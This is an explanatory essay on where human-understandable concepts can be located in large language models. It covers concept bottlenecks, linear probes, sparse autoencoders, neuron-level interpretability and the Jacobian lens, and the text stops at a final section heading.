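# Where to place human-understandable concepts in a large language model: tokens, sentences or paragraphs

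## What a concept bottleneck is, and why text generation makes it harder

Concept-based interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a model's behaviour through ideas people can name, such as "overpriced", "sports" or "bone spur". A neural network passes a list of numbers through successive layers, each of which uses learned weights to compute a new list. Ordinary training doesn't give any single number in those lists a meaning. A concept bottleneck is a layer in which researchers make the numbers stand for named concepts, and the prediction has to pass through that layer. Researchers developed the idea mainly on classifiers, which return one answer per input. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write text one small piece at a time, which makes it much less obvious where to place a concept.

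### From input to concepts to answer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the design that most later work starts from. It splits a network into one part, *g*, that takes the input *x* and returns a list of concept scores *c*, and another, *f*, that takes only *c* and returns the answer *y*. In one application, *x* was a knee x-ray, *c* held scores for ten clinical findings such as bone spurs, and *y* was a grade for the severity of arthritis. In another, the network used scores for 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to identify which of 200 species a bird belonged to. Since *f* receives only the concept scores, the image can affect the answer only through them.

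For the birds, *f* was a single linear layer that computed a weighted sum of the concept scores for each species, and the model predicted the species with the highest sum. The x-ray model used a small three-layer network for *f*, although some later descriptions treat the linear version as the original. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) notes that a sparse linear layer, in which most weights are zero, has since become customary. This layer is attractive because multiplying each concept's weight by its score gives that concept's exact contribution to the answer, and a person can read those contributions as an explanation.

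Training requires examples with three parts: the input, the correct answer and a label for every concept. It also requires two losses, a loss being a number that measures error and that training pushes down. The task loss compares the predicted answer with the correct one. The concept loss compares each predicted concept score with its label. When the two parts learn together, the quantity to minimise is

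total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where λ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the answer. Koh and colleagues call this joint training. They also tried training *g* first and then fitting *f* to its outputs (sequential training), and fitting *f* to the true concept labels without reference to *g* (independent training).

### A restaurant review, worked through

The review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" is a toy example from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a collection of restaurant reviews that crowdworkers labelled for food, ambiance, service and noise. Suppose a bottleneck uses three of those concepts, and *g* returns the probability that the review praises each one. *f* then takes a weighted sum of these scores, subtracts 2, and classifies the review as positive if the result is above zero. The scores and weights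 below are invented for illustration.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after setting food to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.00 |
| Good ambiance | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Good service | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Constant | | | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Total | | | 0.75 | −1.05 |

The total of 0.75 means the model predicts a positive review, with a probability of 68 per cent after the standard conversion (the logistic function). Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the correct labels are good food, good ambiance, bad service and a positive review overall, the three concept losses come to 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 0.43 before rounding, and the task loss is 0.39. With λ at 1, the total loss is 0.82. With λ at 0.01, the concepts add less than 0.005 to the total loss, so training does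 almost nothing to keep the "food" unit about food.

The last column of the table shows an intervention, in which someone changes a concept's value by hand and lets the rest of the model run. With the food score set to 0, the total drops to −1.05, the probability drops to 26 per cent, and the verdict flips to negative. This supports a statement such as "the model would have classified this review as negative if it had not detected good food". The human ratings in the toy example also fall, from four stars out of five for the original review to two for a version rewritten with terrible lobster.

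However, Abraham and colleagues had people rewrite the review, while an intervention in a bottleneck leaves the review alone and changes only the model's score for a concept. Koh and colleagues make this distinction explicit. In their example, swelling does not cause arthritis, but a model may predict arthritis from it, and correcting the model's swelling score may still improve its prediction.

Interventions also let an expert repair mistakes. Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist who replaces wrong concept scores with true ones. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the average error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. But in an x-ray model trained jointly with λ at 0.01, inserting the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse, because the units no longer matched the concepts they were named after. Interventions also helped less when *f*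 was linear than when it was a small network, and the researchers could not explain why. This matters because nearly everyone has preferred the linear version for its readable weights.

Any loss of accuracy was small on these tasks and depended on the data. The joint bottleneck had a lower error than an ordinary network on x-rays (0.418 against 0.441) but a higher one on birds, where it misidentified 19.9 per cent against 17.5. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applied the design to restaurant and film reviews, where ordinary classifiers typically still had the highest task scores.

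In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built a classifier of Yelp reviews and switched off its "overpriced" unit, because people disagree about what counts as expensive. This changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model checked those reviews and found a complaint about price in 2,162 of them, or 79 per cent. For the other 564, either the checker missed the complaint or the unit was responding to something besides price, a fault that researchers call leakage.

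### How a language model produces text

An autoregressive language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token from all the tokens before it and adding that token to the text. A token is a word or a piece of a word that the model treats as one unit. Nearly all such models are transformers, which stack many layers with the same structure. The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every position in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions, then a feed-forward network transforms the result at each position separately (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*).

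The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. A model with 32 layers produces 16,000 hidden states when it reads a 500-token text, and a concept could in principle be encoded in any one of them or spread over several.

Attention in these models is causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the lobster review, the hidden state at "rude" can reflect everything up to that point, including the lobster, but the one at "Excellent" cannot reflect the waiter, who is mentioned later. Only the hidden state at the final position can reflect the whole review.

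To choose a token, the model compares *h*, the hidden state at the latest position after the last layer, with one learned vector for each entry in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce. For each comparison, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products to get a score called a logit. It then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The training loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The step from hidden state to logits is a linear layer, so it resembles the *f* of a concept bottleneck, except that the numbers going into it have no names.

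### What changes when the output is text

Sun and colleagues' classifiers used between 208 and 476 concepts, with the largest set used for a task with 14 possible answers. A language model chooses among far more options. Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-weight model that Guide Labs designed around a concept layer, has a vocabulary of 100,281 entries, according to its Python package page on PyPI. The model makes this choice for every token, so a paragraph of 100 tokens takes 100 decisions where a classifier would make one.

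Most of those decisions have little to do with the concepts a person would list. A "good food" unit makes "lobster" or "delicious" more likely, but it doesn't help the model choose between "is" and "was", close a bracket, or recall the second half of a surname. Users may also ask a language model about anything, so its designers can't limit the list to one subject, as Koh and colleagues could with knees. Sun and colleagues concluded that a concept layer alone cannot capture everything text generation requires.

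Their solution, like that of most later builders, is to add unnamed units beside the named ones to carry the remaining information. This unsupervised channel restores fluency but puts the original guarantee at risk. Koh and colleagues foresaw the problem in 2020, when they discussed adding a direct path from input to answer for cases where the concept list is incomplete. The extra path may also carry information about a listed concept, in which case changing that concept's score by hand no longer changes everything the model has encoded about it. If "good food" also travels through the unnamed units, setting the named unit to zero may not change the next word.

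Tokens also don't correspond one to one with concepts. *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a fill-in-the-blank sentence about someone who can't get home for the holidays because of ____. "Snow", "blizzard", "weather" and "slippery roads" would all fit, and here they all express the idea of bad weather that makes driving dangerous. A next-token model splits its probability among them as separate options, and "slippery roads" is more than one word. A fixed dictionary of equivalents wouldn't solve this, because the words are interchangeable only in some contexts. For example, "blizzard" can't replace "snow" in "snow cone".

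Text generation also makes it harder to get concept labels. Human labels are expensive even for classifiers, as Debole and colleagues note, and machine labeling is also demanding. Sun and colleagues calculated that asking a language model about each of 476 concepts in each of 560,000 short texts would take more than 266 million queries, so they used a measure of similarity between text and concept that takes less computation. A general language model's training text runs to a trillion tokens or more. Labeling it token by token is impractical, so the supervision for a concept usually covers a longer stretch of text than the unit the model predicts.

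### Two meanings of "concept"

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the Guide Labs paper on Steerling-8B, defines a concept as a model variable paired with a human description. The variable can be an activation, an embedding (a learned vector that stands for an item) or a single dimension. It must take part in producing the output, and someone must be able to modify it to change the model's behaviour. In Steerling-8B, the description consists of a short label, a one-sentence explanation and a set of characteristic words.

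Under this definition, a concept can be broad or narrow, as long as a person with suitable expertise can tell whether it is present in a piece of text. Sports, Mediterranean cuisine, ranked-choice ballot counting and sarcasm all qualify. The definition is stricter about the model, which has to use the concept. A successful probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from hidden states, shows only that the hidden states contain the information. Researchers often treat this success as proof that the model represents the concept, but the model may not use the information, in which case the first half of the pair is missing.

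*From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) uses a stricter definition from cognitive science. A concept is a mental representation that people use to sort objects, events and ideas into categories. It supports generalisation and communication, and it stays stable across encounters and individuals. Human concepts also form hierarchies and combine by rule, so someone who knows "overpriced" and "lobster" understands "overpriced lobster" without having met the phrase before.

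Sun and colleagues' "overpriced" unit meets the first definition because it has a name and switching it off changes verdicts. It probably doesn't meet the second, because nothing guarantees that it combines with other units in a systematic way. Shani makes the same point about concept bottlenecks in general. Stability is also doubtful, at least for concepts that researchers extract from finished models. Shani cites comparisons of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. When researchers repeated the training from a different random start, only a fraction of the features reappeared.

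*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) uses *concept* in another technical sense, to mean a hidden variable with a fixed set of values, such as tense (past or present), and assumes that text is generated from such variables. The paper derives from this that a model trained on next-token prediction has hidden states that are approximately a weighted mixture of terms, each representing how probable one variable's values are given the text so far. If that is right, next-token training encourages a model to encode concepts even when it isn't explicitly trained to, although the terms in the mixture would be unlabelled.

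The pair definition best suits the question of placement because it requires an identifiable variable in the model. The cognitive-science definition helps guard against reading too much into the word "concept".

### Span, layer and moment

To put concepts in a language model, designers must choose whether each concept applies to a token, a sentence, or a paragraph-sized run of sentences. Short spans locate a concept precisely but can mislead about meaning. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a sentiment unit stays neutral at the word "zero" and turns strongly positive after "zero complaints". The neutral reading was reasonable for the text so far but useless as a judgement of the whole phrase. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) deals with concepts that take two to four tokens to write. Longer spans suit topics and tone, since a paragraph can be about sports without any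 one word carrying the topic, but they don't show which words were responsible. Some systems combine short and long spans. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), a label marks only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk of text, while the model assigns the concept a probability at every token.

Designers also have to choose which layer holds the bottleneck. *Concept Layers* (2025) notes that earlier language models with built-in bottlenecks tended to put them at the end of the network. This is convenient because only one linear step then separates the concepts from the logits, so each concept's contribution to each possible token can be calculated exactly. But the layers before the bottleneck stay as opaque as they were. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their guarantee covers particular questions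 about a model, not every neuron or attention head inside it. If a concept is used in the middle layers and has turned into a preference for certain words by the last layer, it would be easier to detect in the middle.

Finally, researchers can look for concepts after training or impose them during it. Looking afterwards (a post-hoc method) leaves the model unchanged and needs no labelled training corpus. It can also find concepts that nobody thought to list. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a fixed set may miss what the model has learned for itself. Early tests of post-hoc methods gave poor results. Koh and colleagues trained probes on ordinary image networks and got 9 per cent of the bird attributes wrong, against 3 per cent for the bottleneck. Abraham and colleagues used their reviews to test how well a range of concept-based explanation methods could predict the change in a classifier's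 output if one aspect of the meal changed. Most did no better than a simple baseline that looked up another review with the desired combination of labels. Both studies used models far smaller than today's, for image recognition and sentiment classification, so they are weak evidence of how well a large language model organises its concepts without being trained to.

Imposing concepts fixes where each one is located in the model from the start, but it requires labels and a changed training process, and it may reduce performance. Shani argues that the field should move in this direction. Steerling-8B largely does this. Its makers labelled chunks of text with more than 33,000 concepts, put the concept layer between the last transformer layer and the logits, and trained the concept layer and the transformer together from the beginning. A researcher who reads "snow" from the middle layers of a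 finished model, at the single position before the word appears, makes the opposite choices about timing, layer and length of text.

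## Finding concepts at a single token position

When a language model has processed the lobster review as far as "rude", every layer has a hidden state *h* for that position, a vector of a few thousand numbers. To test whether *h* encodes "bad service", a researcher can train a small classifier to detect the concept from *h*, compute a vector that represents the concept, break *h* down into many candidate concepts, or examine the individual units that helped to produce *h*. These post-hoc methods share the weakness that finding a concept in a hidden state is much easier than showing that the model uses it.

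### Linear probes, and the difference between present and used

A linear probe takes in a hidden state and returns the probability that a concept is there. To train one, researchers run the model on many texts, save the hidden states, label each one for the concept, and fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

w · h + b

comes out high when the label is yes and low when it is no. The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add step that produces a logit. The researchers then count how often the probe is right on new texts.

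High accuracy shows that *h* contains the information, meaning that a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* can recover the label. The model may still not use that information. Suppose the first number in *h* tracks the quality of service perfectly, but every later layer multiplies that number by zero. The probe would always be right, but the number would have no effect on the text the model produces.

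Showing that a model uses a concept takes an intervention. A common one starts from a vector *v* of length one that points along the concept, and removes its share of the hidden state:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

The later layers then run on h′ instead of h. If the next-token predictions change as the concept's name suggests, and removing a random direction has little effect, the model was using the concept at that layer for that text. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the information in another direction, or recover it from earlier positions through attention.

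Removing a concept often does the most damage at a different layer from the one where the concept is easiest to read. *Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026) tested this for 17 concepts in 26 models. It compared removal in the layers where a concept is most separated from its opposite with removal just after them, where the direction between the two stops rotating from layer to layer. Removal at the later point did more damage in 304 of 442 model-concept pairs. In GPT-2-XL, removing negation where it was most separated left 59 per cent of the original separation between hidden states, against 31 per cent one layer later. These two figures do not show whether the model's output changed. In the Gemma models, removal at the later point did more damage only 44 per cent of the time. Removing a concept where it was most separated still had about 600 times the effect of removing a random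 direction there.

### Concept vectors

A concept vector is a direction that stands for a concept. The simplest recipe, the difference of means, takes *n* hidden states from texts with the concept and *m* from texts without it, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (h₁⁺ + … + hₙ⁺)/n − (h₁⁻ + … + hₘ⁻)/m

If each hidden state had only two numbers, and the average was (5, 2) for complaints about service and (1, 2) for praise, the vector would be the difference, (4, 0). Its second number is 0 because both groups have the same average there.

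The recipe captures every average difference between the two groups, including unwanted ones. If the complaints are also longer, *v* will partly encode length. Matched pairs reduce this problem. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that works on the vocabulary vectors behind the logits. Averaging many vector differences, such as "good" minus "bueno" and "bad" minus "malo", gives a direction for English as against Spanish. The words in each pair share a meaning, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels it.

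Researchers can detect a concept by taking the dot product v · h of its vector and the hidden state, where a high value means the same as it does for a probe. They can also steer the model by replacing h with h + αv, then check whether the text changes as intended. Successful steering shows that the model responds to the vector. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction without steering, because a large α can push the hidden state to values that never occur with ordinary text.

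### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that converts *h* into a much longer list of feature activations *z*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

z = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

The encoder *E* and decoder *D* are matrices of learned weights, and *b* and *c* are learned constants. The function σ sets most entries of *z* to zero and allows none to be negative. Each column of *D* is one feature's own vector, so the reconstruction ĥ is a sum of the active features' vectors, each multiplied by its activation, plus the constant. Training minimises

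loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sparsity penalty on z),

where the reconstruction loss on the left is the squared distance between the hidden state and its copy. In the oldest version the penalty is the sum of the activations. The now common TopK version drops the penalty and has σ keep a fixed number of the largest activations, such as 64 out of 16,384.

For the word "rude", the output would be a few dozen numbered but unnamed features with their strengths. To name a feature, researchers show a language model some passages that activate it and ask for a description. They can then compute a detection score by giving a judge model the description and a mix of passages, and counting how often it picks out the ones that activate the feature.

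A low reconstruction loss shows that the features together preserve most of *h*. In the main experiment of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the features accounted for 89 per cent of the variance, leaving 11 per cent in the residual term. But many different sets of vectors can add up to the same hidden state, so good reconstruction doesn't establish that the model itself uses the vectors the autoencoder found.

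The instability that Shani pointed to is one sign that it may not. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured it by training autoencoders on the same data in the same order, but from different random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximise their average similarity, and counted a feature as shared only if its encoder weights and its decoder weights gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). In Pythia 160M, a small model, 42 per cent of about 32,000 features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent of 131,000 were. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so any one training run misses concepts that another would find.

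Gerasimov and colleagues found more overlap among 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Roughly half the features reappeared in nearly every run and a tenth in almost none. But they required only the decoder vectors to match, and they used a small model and only 16,384 features. Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap shrinks as autoencoders grow, so their figure of 30 per cent is probably the better guide to large models.

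Stable features, the ones that reappear, also affect the model's predictions more. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen features, replaced the model's hidden state with the resulting reconstruction, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They switched off four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Switching off stable features still worsened predictions far more. Unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation.

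The unstable features are not just noise, because together they occupy nearly the same region of the vector space in every run. The autoencoder divides that region differently each time, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. In an artificial dataset where the researchers knew the true features, autoencoders recovered 80 widely spread ones almost perfectly, while 20 features crowded into a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. More training doesn't eliminate the instability in GPT-2, where about 8 per cent of features remained unstable after 10 billion tokens. The older penalty-based autoencoders were much more stable, but rebuilt the hidden states less accurately.

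A harsher test is to apply the method to an untrained network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon seemed to show social emotion in response to photographs of people, because the neuroscientists hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed the problem for autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Feature descriptions could still get high detection scores, but the features hardly ever recurred from one seed to the next. The scores are probably high because even a random network gives different tokens different hidden states, so a feature can respond reliably to one word and be described accurately. A high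 detection score is therefore evidence that the description is accurate, but a feature must also recur after retraining and hold up when tested by intervention before it counts as part of how the model works.

### The model's own neurons

Neurons avoid the retraining problem because they are already part of the model, with thousands in each layer's feed-forward network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how a neuron takes in the hidden state, computes a single number (its activation), and adds that number times a fixed vector back into the hidden state. A sparse-autoencoder feature similarly has a trigger and a vector, but switching off a neuron changes the model itself rather than a reconstruction of it.

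Researchers had largely given up on neurons because so many seemed polysemantic, responding to unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a model with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in each neuron. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that in 2023 a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He now estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. He calls the figure preliminary and says it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

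Some firmer evidence had come earlier in the year from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. This removes one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder.

In November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to his essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts for each token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions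 of them. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. This test is easy because even a description as crude as "American places" would distinguish Colorado from most random text, though not from Utah.

In a harder test, the judge predicted a neuron's activation token by token. Tigges and colleagues switched off the real neuron, put in the predicted values where it fires strongly, and repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. This is direct evidence about how the model uses the neuron, because a wrong description would have left the model's predictions impaired. The test covers only strong activations, where they found neurons have most of their influence.

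In reply to the sparsity result, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent across the Gemma 3 family, but the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply also notes that Goodfire left one always-active expert untouched. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, although ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12 per cent. These results are compatible with the finding that single neurons are readable, but they mean that a full account of one token in a large model could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

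*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), also from November and from Anthropic's Fellows Program, suggests that earlier researchers focused on neurons' inputs when they should have looked at their outputs. Shone and Dunlap examined both the text that activates a neuron and the vector the neuron adds, which they read as words with a tool called the J-lens. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is clearly polysemantic, but in both cases it makes "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of those neurons stood for concepts related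 to the fact.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, however, reports that even the neurons most important to a concept consistently respond to others, though each concept tends to have its own range of activation strengths. Knowing that a neuron is active can therefore be too little to identify the concept without knowing how strongly it is active. The finding is compatible with the "John" example, since one output can serve several inputs. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods.

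### Is a concept a direction?

Linear probes, concept vectors and sparse autoencoders all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a language model represents concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Two more specific claims usually accompany it. The first is that concepts combine by addition, so the vector for "overpriced lobster" is the sum of the vectors for "overpriced" and "lobster". The second is that a vector's length represents the strength of the concept, so the vectors for "slightly rude" and "extremely rude" point in the same direction but differ in length.

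The weighted mixture derived in *Concept Component Analysis* is a mathematical reason to expect something like this after the last layer. In symbols,

h ≈ A × (log-probabilities of every concept's values, given the text so far) + constant,

where *A* is a fixed matrix of mixing weights. The derivation needs the token vectors to be varied enough to span the whole space. It also requires that swapping one next token for another barely shifts which concepts are probable, and that the text so far leaves almost no doubt about any concept. The last condition is the hardest to accept at a position as early as "Excellent", before the waiter has come up.

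The formula leads to a different kind of autoencoder. When a concept is certainly present, its probability is 1 and the logarithm is 0, but in an ordinary sparse autoencoder 0 means the concept is absent. The method therefore drops the usual σ and applies the sparsity penalty after converting the values back to approximate probabilities. On 27 concepts with matched word pairs, its features correlated at roughly 0.70 to 0.80 with the estimates of supervised linear classifiers, against 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. Because those classifiers are probes, the comparison tests how well the features track which concepts are present, not which ones the model uses. In tests on 113 datasets where classifiers had few training examples, the new features' advantage was not statistically significant.

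Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested the two specific claims by trying to build vectors that break them. He used gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, to find a single steering vector *v* and four strengths α such that adding α*v* steers a model towards a different task at each strength. One task was writing with negative sentiment. If strength were only length, a larger α should have produced more of the same behaviour. He also found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third, which breaks the claim about addition.

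Hewitt's vectors can be criticized as artificial, because he designed them to misbehave and nothing shows that reading ordinary text ever produces them. He sees no reason to regard averages of hidden states or autoencoder features as more natural, given that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better. He argues that anyone who wants the distinction should define "natural" precisely and defend the definition. That is a fair challenge, but his experiments still show only how a model can respond to a vector added from outside. *Concept Component Analysis* makes a claim about the hidden states that text produces, so that claim and his results could both be right.

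Hewitt allows that some directions may behave linearly. He also mentions earlier work on a milder exception, in which models arrange the days of the week in a ring, so reading off the day takes two directions instead of one. Even if his vectors are unusual, I think he is right that a steering vector that works at one strength needs testing again at every other strength and in combination with any other vector.

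## Which layers hold concepts that can be put into words

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a language model has to work out that the animal is a spider, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A researcher could use a probe to look for "spider" at any layer, but would have to think of that concept first. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which scores every token in the model's vocabulary, so researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance. They used it to find which layers of Anthropic's Claude models hold concepts that the models could put into words.

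### Nudging a hidden state and reading off words

Suppose someone slightly changes the hidden state *h* at one position after layer ℓ. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden state at that position and, through attention, at later ones. For a small nudge, the shift is roughly proportional to the nudge, and a matrix called the Jacobian holds the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over many positions in 1,000 texts to get a single matrix J for each layer. (In practice they calculate it with backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in training, instead of trying out nudges.) To read a hidden state, they compute

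token probabilities = softmax(U · norm(J h)),

where norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before its output, U holds the vocabulary vectors that produce the logits, and softmax converts logits into probabilities. Sorting the result gives a ranked list of tokens.

The averaging matters because the effect of a nudge in one text depends on how the model is using the concept there. In the prompt about legs, strengthening "spider" makes "8" more likely, which doesn't help to recognise spiders in other texts. Over many texts such effects largely cancel out, leaving the direction's tendency to make the model write "spider" at some point. The list therefore contains concepts that the model is disposed to mention now or later, and it predicts the next token poorly.

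Two older tools come closer to predicting the model's final output. The logit lens leaves out J and compares *h* directly with the vocabulary vectors, which works in late layers but mostly returns word fragments in earlier ones. The tuned lens learns a separate map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction, so it tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate steps. For a question whose answer, "red", required identifying Mars first, the tuned lens gave "red" from the early layers on, while the J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively deeper layers.

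### Where the readable layers begin and end

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, so layer 50 is halfway through the model. In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens returns mostly noise. Between roughly layers 38 and 92, it returns abstract concepts, which often persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, it returns the token the model is about to write.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about an old painting while instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits. The copied sentence showed no sign of the fruit, but partway through the word "crookedly", the readout included "fruit" and "imagine" in intermediate layers and "orange" across a range of layers. In the final layers, the readout changed to "edly", the rest of the word.

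A concept may be readable in only part of this band. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the list at around layer 71, and 42 followed about eight layers later. The answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. Someone reading a single layer would have seen only one step of the calculation.

The lower boundary is less certain than the upper one. The J-lens might fail in early layers only because they are so far from the output that an average Jacobian describes the connection badly. To check this without relying on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the input vector for a country's name with a blend of two countries' vectors and tracked where the resulting hidden state lay between the two. In early layers it moved in proportion to the blend, but from about layer 38 it snapped to one country or the other. This shows that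 something changes at that depth, but it does not prove that earlier layers lack concepts the model could name. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* cites a newer variant, the R-lens, that reads early layers better. Layer 38 is therefore probably best taken as the point where the J-lens starts to work.

### A small part of the hidden state, used for some tasks and not others

Within the readable band, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position, and together they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the hidden state. They represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because a word like "shark" also activates the vectors for "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were present anywhere in the band, and only one or two at any single layer.

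Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these concepts by swapping them. They measured how far the hidden state pointed along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts at every position, and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step like this, swapping in a random concept of the same kind produced the matching answer in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

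Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the numbers. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector already contains a little of "8" and that the animal swap changes the answer directly, because both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

A further experiment compared the J-lens vectors with everything else that encodes the same concept. The researchers computed a difference-of-means vector for each middle step and split it into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically held only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they also prevented the model from rewriting the concept into the J-lens directions at later layers, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6 per cent. This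 is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it separates the part of the vector that drives the answer from a larger part that only correlates with the concept.

But many tasks don't depend on these directions. When the model was asked to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When it was asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish despite the swap, so it must have encoded the language somewhere else too. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width with no number in the readout, and numbers appeared only when a question called for the character count. A concept's absence from the J-lens is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using it.

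Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, across a wide range of layers, had similarly uneven effects. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, but sentiment classification hardly changed. Sentiment classification is a standard test for concept bottlenecks, so good results on it may be weak evidence that a bottleneck captures the concepts a model reasons with.

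The swaps also failed for some kinds of concept. Swapping small numbers at normal strength worked in none of 48 trials, while swapping one country for another gave the right capital, language, continent or other fact in 42 of 48. Either the model handles small numbers outside these directions, or the vector for a token such as "three" doesn't match the model's own representation of the number.

Gurnee and colleagues call the readable part of the model a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that the brain broadcasts a few conscious contents to many specialised processes. They claim the two are similar in function, not in architecture, and take no position on whether the models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They had put questions to the team while the paper was still being revised.

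### From "black" to "black hole"

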